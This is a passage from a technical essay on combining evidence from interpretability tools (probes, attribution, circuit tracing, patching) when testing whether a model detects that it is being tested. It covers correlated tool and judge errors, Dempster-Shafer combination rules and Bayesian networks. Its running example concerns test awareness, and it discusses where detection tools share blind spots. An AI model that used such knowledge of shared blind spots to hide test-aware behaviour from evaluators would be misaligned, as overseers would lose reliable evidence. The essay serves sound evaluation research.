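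Their remedy is a score that compares the largest neglected part of the calculation with the estimate itself. It flagged the missing head. On Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. *CircuitKIT* (2026) names an alternative, ACDC, which searches by pruning connections without any linear approximation.

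### Agreement among attribution methods

Researchers have studied agreement most thoroughly among methods that score inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

One study compared six methods on four datasets. Four of the methods used gradients, while LIME and KernelSHAP altered the input and fitted a simple model to the results. On a news classifier, the gradient methods' word rankings were more similar to each other than to those of LIME or KernelSHAP. On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But plain gradients and Integrated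 Gradients disagreed strongly, probably because only Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by a change in the input. Agreement in this study seems to depend heavily on whether two methods have similar formulas.

Mathematics makes some agreement between tools nearly certain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients as the change in the input gets smaller. An investigator should learn almost nothing from their agreement when the change is small. Developers can also create agreement on purpose by making it a training objective for the model, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

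Disagreement can be equally hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods differ in how they define an absent input, what they compare the prompt with, and other choices. If one method compares a prompt with a blank and another with a paraphrase, their scores may differ without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependence between inputs alone can make methods disagree, even when the model simply adds the inputs' effects.

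An investigator cannot confirm an attribution by running the method on a simpler model that makes the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) found across 24 datasets that attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type but much less between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models.

Consensus among tools carries some information. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two kinds of classifier on strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so no position or word deserved more credit than another. The six attribution methods they tested still favoured some positions. In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the method that differed most from the others also spread credit least evenly across positions. The same was true across word types in four of the six combinations.

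An outlier is therefore suspect, though the result is partly to be expected, because if most methods spread their scores fairly evenly, any outlier must spread them unevenly. The result also doesn't show that the majority is right, since comparing methods can't reveal a bias they all share. On a second task, about statements of cause and effect, attributions for the older classifier leaned slightly towards the last sentence. That lean could come from the classifier itself, in which case the attributions are correct.

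### One tool aimed by another

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that traces a circuit towards a probe's score, whereas most circuit tracing explains the model's next token. The resulting circuit explains why the probe fired, so if the probe detects the wrong thing, the circuit explains the wrong thing too.

Palit and colleagues' own examples include several suspicious features. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and fired almost equally on positive and negative prompts, so it seems to mark the kind of text. One feature for reasoning fired on comparisons such as "formal or casual", which suggests that it detects a question format. The paper warns that probes trained on correlated labels may capture style, and that the method cannot detect features that the transcoder omits or merges.

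They also removed features from Gemma-2-2B. Removing features found only in the toxicity probe's circuit cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the next token's circuit changed that token every time and left the score almost unchanged. A circuit traced towards a test-awareness probe would therefore add little evidence for H, which concerns the model's answer. It would be more useful as a check on the probe. If the main feature in the circuit detects numbered options, the investigator should trust the probe less.

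The restated version of H, in which a probe finds the part of the activations that marks a test and the investigator applies every other tool to that part, has a similar drawback. The tools address the same claim, but if the probe has found the prompts' layout instead, all their results will be about layout. The investigator can reduce this risk by training two probes on different sets of prompts and checking whether intervening on each probe's direction gives the same result.

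### One analyst for every tool

A person or language model has to interpret each tool's output, for example by deciding what a feature responds to or whether a highlighted phrase is about testing. If the same person or model interprets all the outputs, one mistaken expectation can affect every tool's result.

Using several language models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the pairs they all agreed on. The gap may overstate the models' faults, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately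 included many pairs on which people disagree. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. These experiments didn't involve interpretability results, but they suggest that a second labelling model should at least come from another family.

A second analyst may help more than another tool. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how well people assess correlations, adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than giving one expert more methods. The second analyst should work without seeing the first analyst's conclusions.

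An analyst can also create agreement by stopping when it appears. Suppose a probe is positive, and the analyst tries up to three attribution methods until one agrees. Each attribution method has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and their errors are independent. At least one will agree in 99% of true cases and 49% of false ones. A reader who hears only about the agreement should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 2, rather than the 4 that would apply if the analyst had tried only one method.

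Stopping early does no harm if the analyst reports every result. Two negative results followed by a positive one have a combined ratio of 0.25 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, which is evidence against H. But analysts often lack a good rule for such conflicts. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

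### The equivalent number of independent tools

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n sources, the equivalent number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two sources' errors. The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate, that their errors are normally distributed, and that every pair has the same correlation.

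If each source's error has variance v, the average of m independent sources has an error variance of v/m. The average of n sources whose errors have pairwise correlation r has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal and solving for m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Number of tools | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
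| Unlimited | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.25 |

Three tools whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent tools, and adding more such tools can never raise the total above two. Kohli applied the formula behind these figures to nine language models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and found that they were worth 2.2 independent judges.

For three equally accurate tools with normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors halves the total weight of evidence. Halving the weight in the running example would reduce the combined ratio from 72 to √72, or about 8.5, and the probability of H from 94.7% to 68%. This is only a rough guide, because the example's tools give yes-or-no results and aren't equally accurate, and their errors may be more strongly correlated when H is false than when it is true.

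Clemen and Winkler's formula needs the correlation between tools' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their estimates. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports correlations of 0.60 between *Time* magazine staff forecasting its advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. It attributes such correlations to experts' similar training and access to the same information, which is much like tools sharing prompts or activations. But these are correlations between estimates, and good estimates resemble each other because they are close to the truth. The correlation between the experts' errors may be much lower.

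### Choosing tools with separate assumptions

| Pair of tools | What they share |
|---|---|
| Gradient attribution and a gradient-based circuit search | The approximation, and often the prompts |
| Feature inspection and circuit tracing through the same features | The dictionary |
| A probe and a circuit traced towards it | The probe's direction and training labels |
| A probe and exact patching of whole components, on separate prompts | The model, and the analyst unless a second person reads the results |

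The last pair, probing and patching, shares the fewest assumptions. A probe can give a false alarm by detecting information that the model never uses. Patching avoids this error because it measures whether the answer changes. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work in which a patch reproduced an output through disconnected and dormant components, a problem that can't affect a probe reading an unaltered run. The two tools' assumptions are no longer separate if the researcher patches only along the probe's direction. The ranking in the table is based on how the tools work, since the error correlations above come from comparing different models, not different tools on one model.

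Making tools more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them less alike. When Gorbett and colleagues paired simple probes on models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation between the probes' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, that share rose slightly. Reading the models' activations instead of their answers reduced shared errors more, from 13.3% to 9.1%, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were still at least as correlated as those of the answers.

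The same trade-off applies when choosing a tool to pair with the probe in the running example. Attribution has a false-alarm rate of 0.2. If its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the probe's, both tools give a false alarm in 11.5% of false cases. With a fully independent tool whose false-alarm rate is 0.4, the figure would be 12%, so that tool would be no better than attribution unless its hit rate were higher.

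## Dempster-Shafer theory

A probe that finds the representation "this is a test" supports two possible states of the model, "encoded but unused" and "encoded and used", without favoring either. A Bayesian investigator needs a prior to divide the probability between them. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the investigator leave the support undivided. It also distinguishes having no evidence for a claim from having evidence against it, which a single probability can't do. But on a yes-or-no question such as H, it gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem and needs the same independence assumption.

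### Mass, belief and plausibility

In the 1960s, the statistician Arthur Dempster worked on ways to draw conclusions from data without a prior. Glenn Shafer developed these methods into a general theory of evidence, which he published as a book in 1976. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, describes belief as something people distribute. They can assign some of it to single hypotheses and some only to groups of hypotheses.

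The theory has three main quantities, which Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, defines along these lines:

- **Mass** is the share of belief that goes to a set of hypotheses and that the evidence gives no grounds for dividing among the set's members. All the masses add up to 1.
- **Belief** in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply the claim.
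- **Plausibility** is the total mass on sets that do not contradict the claim. It equals 1 minus the belief in the claim's negation.

The simplest kind of evidence resembles testimony from a witness who may be unreliable, a case Shafer traces to the seventeenth-century bishop George Hooper. If the witness is reliable with probability p, the testimony justifies a belief of p in what the witness reports. The remaining 1 − p is uncommitted mass on the set of all hypotheses. It doesn't count against the report, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

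In an example with invented numbers, an investigator might assign a mass of 0.7 to {unused, used} after a positive probe and the remaining 0.3 to the set of all three states. Belief that the model encodes the concept is then 0.7. Belief in "used" is 0 because no evidence supports it specifically, and its plausibility is 1 because no evidence contradicts it.

### Dempster's rule

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one by every mass from the other, and gives each product to the hypotheses that the two sets have in common:

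m(A) = [sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − κ)

κ is the **conflict**, the sum of the products for which B and C share no hypothesis. The rule discards those products and divides the others by 1 − κ so that they add up to 1 again.

Now add an intervention that puts 0.5 on {used} and leaves 0.5 uncommitted.

| | Intervention: 0.5 on {used} | Intervention: 0.5 uncommitted |
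|---|---|---|
| Probe: 0.7 on {unused, used} | 0.35 on {used} | 0.35 on {unused, used} |
| Probe: 0.3 uncommitted | 0.15 on {used} | 0.15 uncommitted |

No two sets contradict each other, so κ is 0 and there is nothing to rescale.

| Claim | Belief and plausibility after the probe | After the intervention as well |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Encoded but unused | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 |
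| Absent | 0 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.15 |
| Encoded, whether used or not | 0.7 and 1 | 0.85 and 1 |

Belief in "used" is 0.5, the same as from the intervention alone. It would still be 0.5 if the probe's mass on the pair were 0.1 or 0.99, because the masses on {used} always add up to 0.5. More mass on the pair only makes "absent" less plausible.

A Bayesian calculation gives the probe more influence. With the earlier priors of 0.6 for "absent" and 0.2 for each of the other states, and each state's plausibility used as the likelihood of the result, the intervention alone raises the probability of "used" from 20% to 33%. Adding the probe raises it to 51%, and a perfect probe would raise it to 67%. The probe lowers the probability of "absent", and the Bayesian calculation has to divide the difference between the two remaining states. The belief function doesn't have to divide it, so it doesn't give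 "used" support that the probe can't provide.

A negative probe result would conflict with the evidence for "used". If the probe put 0.7 on {absent}, then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the mass would fall on contradictory pairs. Dempster's rule would discard that mass and divide the rest by 0.65, giving a belief of 0.23 in "used" and 0.54 in "absent".

### The same answer as Bayes

For the running example, the investigator needs to turn likelihood ratios into masses. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) shows that a support of p for a claim is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). The investigator should therefore assign a mass of 1 − 1/L to H when a result's ratio L is above 1, and a mass of 1 − L to "not H" when L is below 1. The formula for H is also Heckerman's formula for a certainty factor.

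Suppose the probe and attribution are positive but the circuit search finds nothing.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Mass on H | Mass on not H | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probe | 3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Positive attribution | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Negative circuit search | 0.444 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| All three combined | 5.33 | 0.830 | 0.094 | 0.075 |

The two positive results combine to give H a mass of 0.917, and their conflict with the circuit search is 0.917 × 0.556 = 0.51. After rescaling, H has a belief of 0.83 and a plausibility of 0.91.

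The prior can be treated as one more source, with 0.2 on H and 0.8 on "not H". Combining it with the other three by Dempster's rule gives H a probability of 57.1%, the same as Bayes' theorem gives. This is far below the interval from 0.83 to 0.91 because belief and plausibility summarise only the three results, without the prior. They are therefore not limits on the probability that H is true.

The answers match because plausibilities multiply. A combined set contains a particular hypothesis h only if both of the original sets contained it, so

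Pl(h) = Pl1(h) × Pl2(h) / (1 − κ)

The division by 1 − κ affects every hypothesis equally and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the plausibilities can be used as likelihoods. In the table, the combined plausibilities of H and "not H" are 0.906 and 0.170, and their ratio is 5.33, the product of the three likelihood ratios. Pearl shows that the match holds for any number of hypotheses if the investigator combines the evidence with an ordinary prior as the last step. This is also why the 51% in the three-state example could be calculated from plausibilities.

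Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, and Dempster's rule has the same condition. Shafer states it as a requirement that the uncertainties behind the bodies of evidence be distinct. If they aren't, the investigator can sometimes separate them by listing the hypotheses in more detail. Shafer imagines Sherlock Holmes with evidence that a burglar was an insider and evidence that the burglar was tall. If an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the hypotheses must include whether a stool was available. This is the same remedy as adding a state for misleading prompts to a Bayesian calculation, and it works only for shared causes that the investigator has thought of.

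### Zadeh's counterexample

Dividing by 1 − κ can produce strange results when the conflict is large. Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known example in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The two diagnoses are compatible only when both are a tumour, and that product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict κ is therefore 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and gives the tumour a belief of 1, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

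One defence of the rule is that the fault lies in the doctors' numbers. The first doctor gave concussion no mass and the second gave meningitis none, so each ruled out a disease completely. If both were right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' theorem would give the same result from these numbers, because a likelihood of zero eliminates a hypothesis permanently.

Shafer's model of coded messages, as Pearl describes it, shows when discarding the conflict makes sense. The messages come from a consistent source, but we don't know which codes the sender used. If a pair of codes would make two messages contradict each other, the sender can't have used that pair, so we can discard it and rescale the probabilities of the remaining pairs. This reasoning doesn't apply to two doctors who contradict each other, because one of them may be wrong.

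An investigator can allow for such mistakes by **discounting** each source. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) defines this as multiplying the source's masses by its reliability and leaving the rest uncommitted. Treating each doctor as 99% reliable is enough to cut belief in the tumour from 1 to 0.015. But *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting cannot solve every problem in advance and points out that no theory tells us beforehand when to trust the rule's result.

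Other researchers handle the conflict differently. Philippe Smets's transferable belief model leaves it on the empty set. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) interprets the mass there as the amount of contradiction between the sources, but it could also mean that the true explanation is missing from the list. Ronald Yager's rule treats the conflict as uncommitted mass. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the claim that one or the other hypothesis is true. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) favours rules including PCR5, which returns each conflicting product to the two hypotheses involved, in proportion to their masses.

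| Rule | Belief in meningitis | Belief in concussion | Belief in tumour | Where the remaining mass goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None remains |
| Dempster, with 1% discounting | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 uncommitted |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 uncommitted |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", the rest on the other pairs |
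| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | None remains |

R Project's *Zadeh Example* reaches the same masses as Dubois and Prade's rule by changing the model instead of the combination rule. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one doctor is right. The tumour then has a plausibility of 0.02, while the other two diseases each have 0.99. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) uses possibility theory to assess each hypothesis from each source separately, rather than combining the doctors' opinions mechanically. This prevents the false certainty but leaves largely unsolved how to pool the opinions into a single degree of confidence.

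As Denœux notes, the alternative rules for handling conflict are generally not associative, so the answer can depend on which results the investigator combines first. In the running example, Yager's rule gives H a belief of 0.41 if the investigator combines the two positive results first, but 0.69 if they combine the probe with the negative circuit search and then add attribution. Dempster's rule gives 0.83 in any order.

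Zadeh's extreme case shouldn't arise when the investigator sets masses from likelihood ratios, because any tool that sometimes produces both false positives and false negatives leaves some mass uncommitted. A large conflict can also occur when nothing has gone wrong. In the running example, two positives followed by a negative circuit search produce a conflict of 0.51, but this combination will occur in about 10% of cases if the tools are independent and their error rates are correct.

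### Whether belief is the right quantity

Pearl's deeper objection is that belief measures the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, but we usually want the probability that the claim is true. In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses correctly which it is. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich she made.

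But while the sandwich is unknown, neither heads nor tails would prove that Paul wins, so the belief that he wins is 0. If Mary reveals whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin would prove a win, and the belief rises to 0.5 in either case. Someone who acted on belief alone might pay Mary for this information even though it doesn't change the chance of winning. A developer who based a decision on belief in H could likewise pay for an experiment that would raise the belief by the same amount whatever its result.

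The gap between belief and plausibility can also be a misleading measure of ignorance. In a puzzle Pearl uses, one of three prisoners is guilty, all equally likely, and a jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. The jailer would have to name prisoner 2 if prisoner 3 were guilty, but we don't know how often the jailer would choose prisoner 2 over prisoner 3 if prisoner 1 were guilty. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to one-half. Dempster's rule sets both belief and plausibility at exactly one-half, so the gap is zero even though we don't know how the jailer chooses.

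A belief function also can't represent a pair of conditional probabilities when the prior is missing, as Pearl shows. The probe's hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.3 are such a pair. An investigator can convert a particular result into a mass, as in the running example, but can't use a belief function to record how the probe behaves in general.

Programmers often got around this by encoding the rule "if A, then B" as "not A, or B" and putting a mass on it. Suppose B follows from A with certainty 0.9 and from "not A" with certainty 0.7. Our belief in B should be at least 0.7 even if we know nothing about A, but Dempster's rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because proving B without knowing A requires both rules to hold.

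In reply to Pearl, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts his argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a theory always needs an interpretation independent of the reasoning process. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) agrees with him that provability fits the definition of belief, but asks whether it justifies the way Dempster-Shafer theory updates beliefs.

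Smets's model also separates holding beliefs from making decisions. Before a decision, it divides each mass equally among the members of its set. After the positive probe and the intervention in the three-state example, this gives "used" a probability of 0.5 + 0.35/2 + 0.15/3 = 72.5%, compared with 51% from the priors. However, the investigator had no evidence for splitting the probe's support equally between "unused" and "used".

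Pearl would limit belief functions to translating people's informal statements into likelihoods. When colleagues say that a feature makes them "20% sure" of H, they usually mean that it gives H some support, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. For yes-or-no questions, there seems to be little reason to go beyond the likelihoods. In a test on Pathfinder, a program that diagnosed lymph-node disease, simple Bayes did better than a method related to Dempster-Shafer theory.

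### A rule for overlapping evidence

Interpretability researchers often know that two sources overlap but cannot say how. For these cases, Denœux's 2007 paper proposes the **cautious rule**, which breaks each source's masses down into separate supports for particular sets. Dempster's rule would multiply the uncommitted parts of two supports for the same set. The cautious rule keeps only the smaller uncommitted part, which belongs to the stronger support, so combining a result with a copy of itself changes nothing.

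Suppose all three results in the running example are positive, and attribution and the circuit search overlap because they use the same gradient approximation. These two assign masses of 0.75 and 0.833 to H, so the cautious rule keeps 0.833. Combining that with the probe's 0.667 by Dempster's rule leaves a mass of 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 uncommitted, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 18. The probability of H is then 81.8%, instead of the 94.7% obtained by treating all three results as independent. If the probe overlapped with the other two as well, the ratio would be 6 and the probability 60%.

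The rule ignores how much the sources overlap. The first three cases in the table below come from earlier examples. In the last case, attribution gives a false alarm whenever the circuit search does, but the two tools are independent when H is true.

| Pair of positive results | Ratio from multiplying | Ratio from the cautious rule | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools A and B, with independent errors | 361 | 19 | 361 |
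| Tools C and D, with mostly shared errors | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Probe and attribution on the crime novel | 12 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Attribution and circuit search, with shared false alarms | 24 | 6 | 4.8 |

The cautious rule comes close when the tools share most of their errors, but it discards nearly all of the second result when they share none. It can also overstate the evidence, as in the last row. There, attribution is more likely to confirm a false alarm from the circuit search than a correct detection, so its agreement makes H less likely than the circuit search alone would. No rule based only on the two masses could account for this.

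The rule also assumes that both sources are reliable. If the investigator trusts only that at least one of two independent sources is reliable, the investigator can use a disjunctive rule instead. This rule puts mass on H only when both sources support H, so combining attribution with the circuit search would give a belief of 0.75 × 0.833 = 0.625. This is lower than the belief from either source alone because the investigator doesn't know which to trust.

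Denœux tested the cautious rule on simulated data with two classes and ten features. Within each class, nine features were equally correlated with one another, at 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and the tenth was independent. The unnormalised Dempster's rule classified better when the correlation was 0, and the cautious rule did better at 0.5 and 0.9. This supports using the cautious rule for correlated evidence, although the simulation had only one kind of dependence and didn't include the misleading agreement in the last row of the table.

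A compromise between the two rules did neither best nor worst at all three correlations. It has a setting s, where 0 gives the cautious rule and 1 gives Dempster's. For two supports with uncommitted parts x and y, the combined uncommitted part is

log_s [1 + (s^x − 1)(s^y − 1) / (s − 1)]

With the simulation's setting of 0.01, attribution and the circuit search have a joint ratio of about 10, which is between the 6 from the cautious rule and the 24 from multiplying. Adding the probe gives H a probability of 88%. Denœux suggests choosing the setting from examples with known answers. An investigator who has such examples could also use them to measure the tools' joint error rates and calculate the correct ratio directly.

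### Inside a linear probe

Denœux (2018) shows that logistic regression, a common choice for a linear probe, already performs a Dempster-Shafer combination. The probe multiplies each activation by a fitted coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. We can divide the constant among the products and treat each resulting term, w, as a piece of evidence. A positive w supports "test" and a negative one supports "ordinary request", in both cases with a mass of 1 − exp(−|w|).

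Dempster's rule then adds up the weights on each side. If the totals are W+ for "test" and W− for "ordinary request", rescaling the plausibilities to sum to 1 gives

P(test) = 1 / (1 + exp(W− − W+))

which is the probe's usual output. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, but the masses also depend on their size.

| W+ | W− | Mass on "test" | Mass on "ordinary request" | Uncommitted | Probe's output |
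|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 50% |

Both rows give an output of 50%, but the probe found nothing relevant in the first and strong signs of both classes in the second, as it might for an exam question in the middle of a casual chat. An investigator might respond to the first result by looking at another layer, and to the second by examining which parts of the prompt support each class. Denœux also proposes letting a classifier return both classes when the evidence doesn't clearly favour one, which reduces errors but makes its answers less precise.

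The masses are less well determined than the probability, though. Training fixes the constant but not how to divide it among the activations, and different divisions give different totals of evidence on each side. One option is to use the masses that commit to as little as possible. The choice of coordinates also matters, because rotating the activation space and the coefficients together leaves the probe's output unchanged but can change how much of the evidence appears to conflict.

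The combination also treats the activations as independent pieces of evidence, which they rarely are. Fitting the coefficients together can keep the output accurate despite correlations, but it doesn't make the masses reliable.

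## Bayesian models of tools that err together

The cautious rule discards part of any overlapping evidence because it uses no information about how much the sources overlap. An investigator with even a rough idea of the overlap can do better by using Bayes' theorem with error rates for one tool that depend on the result of another.

### The running example with dependence

Suppose attribution and the circuit search rely on the same gradient approximation. Overall, the circuit search still gives a positive result in 60% of cases where H is true and 10% of cases where H is false. When attribution is positive, those rates rise to 70% and 40%, so the circuit search's likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 instead of 6. The combined ratio for three positives falls from 72 to 3 × 4 × 1.75 = 21. With prior odds of 0.25, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 21 = 5.25, and the probability of H is 84% instead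 of 94.7%.

The overall rates also imply that, after a negative attribution, the circuit search is positive in 20% of true cases (because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6) and 2.5% of false ones (because 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1). The investigator can now treat the two tools as a single tool with four possible results.

| Attribution | Circuit search | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if the tools were independent |
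|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 | 24 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the tools were independent, whether both results are positive or both are negative. This model needs eight error rates for the three tools, compared with six if all three are independent and 14 with no assumptions.

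### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Often the investigator knows each tool's overall rates and suspects only that the dependence between the tools is not negative. That is, once we know whether H is true, a positive result from one tool never makes a positive result from the other less likely. The rates and this assumption are enough to put limits on the posterior.

Let t be the chance that attribution and the circuit search are both positive if H is true, and f the same chance if H is false. If the two results were independent, t would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and f would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Non-negative dependence can't make either smaller. Two results can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so t is at most 0.6 and f is at most 0.1. The ratio t / f is therefore at least 0.48 / 0.1 = 4.8 and at most 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. Multiplying by the probe's likelihood ratio of 3 and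 the prior odds of 0.25 gives posterior odds between 3.6 and 22.5, so the probability of H is between 78% and 96%.

The upper limit is higher than the 94.7% from independence because dependence among true cases makes both tools positive more often when H is true, which strengthens the evidence from two positives. Only dependence among false cases weakens it. The lower limit is for the worst combination, in which the tools share as many false alarms as possible but no more hits than chance would produce.

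If the dependence could also be negative, the limits widen to 75% and 100%. If the probe's errors might also overlap with those of the other two tools, and every joint rate is at least as high as independence implies, the limits are 52% and 96%. An investigator with good reason to think the probe's errors are independent of the other tools' errors can therefore rule out much of that range.

### A belief network for the three tools

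The rates of 0.7 and 0.4 show that two tools overlap, but not why. A **belief network** includes the reasons. Heckerman describes it as a diagram whose nodes are uncertain variables, joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. An arrow from X to Y means that the probability of Y may depend on X. Each node has a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A missing arrow means that two variables are independent once we know certain others. In the burglar alarm story, no arrow runs from the burglary to Dr. Watson's call, because he responds to the alarm and not to the burglar. The missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities Heckerman needs for that story's six yes-or-no variables from 63 to 12.

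A network for the running example could have these six nodes:

- H.
- A rival explanation, "encoded but unused". An arrow from H leads to it because it can be true only if H is false.
- A shared-error node for the gradient estimates, which may be sound, inflated or too small. An arrow from H leads to it because estimates can hide an important component only if there is one.
- The probe's result, with arrows from H and the rival explanation.
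- The attribution result, with arrows from H and the shared-error node.
- The circuit result, with arrows from the same two nodes.

The probability of any complete set of states is then a product with one factor per node:

P(H) × P(rival | H) × P(gradients | H) × P(probe | H, rival) × P(attribution | H, gradients) × P(circuit | H, gradients)

No arrow runs from the gradients to the probe because this probe doesn't use them. Omitting the arrow from the rival explanation to attribution is more doubtful because it assumes that an unused encoding never gets a high attribution score.

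We can keep the earlier numbers for the rival explanation. It holds in a quarter of false cases, and the probe is positive in 90% of those and 10% of the other false cases. The following invented numbers for the gradients reproduce the rates of 0.7 and 0.4.

| Gradient estimates | How often if H is true | How often if H is false | Attribution and circuit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 7.7% | 7.7% | Both always positive |
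| Too small | 14.0% | Never | Both always negative |
| Sound | 78.3% | 92.3% | Independent; positive in 92% and 67% of true cases, 13% and 2.5% of false ones |

After three positive results, the probability of H is 84%, as before. The network also splits the other 16% into 12% for "encoded but unused" and 4% for "not encoded". The probability that the gradient estimates are inflated has risen from 7.7% to 27%.

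This suggests checking the gradient estimates next, by replacing the same activations and measuring the exact effects. If the check shows that the estimates are sound, the probability of H rises to 99%. If it shows that they are inflated, the inflation explains away the attribution and circuit results, and the probability of H falls to 43%, the figure for the probe alone.

### Where the numbers can come from

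The best way to estimate the dependence between the tools is to count their joint results on models for which the investigator already knows whether H is true, such as models with planted behaviours. A precise estimate requires many cases. Out of 100 cases where H is false, attribution will be positive in about 20, and the circuit search might be positive in eight of those. Eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the posterior could be between 77% and 92% even if every other number were exact.

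Expert judgement can fill some gaps. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider it inevitable that expert judgement will keep an important role in arguments that software is dependable. According to Heckerman, experts find it easier to judge whether two things are independent than to give numbers, so it makes sense to draw the arrows before asking for probabilities. Specific questions are also easier to answer than general ones. "How often would this search find a component by mistake if the gradient estimates were sound?" is easier than "How often does this search make mistakes?", because the second requires mentally averaging over all the possible reasons for a mistake.

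High confidence is hard to justify when the inputs are judgements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system is safe from misuse in cyberattacks. It conjectures that very high confidence in the argument's basic claims would be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about uncertain future outcomes. The argument holds only if all of its claims are true, and it assumes they are independent. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence.

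### Estimating error rates without known answers

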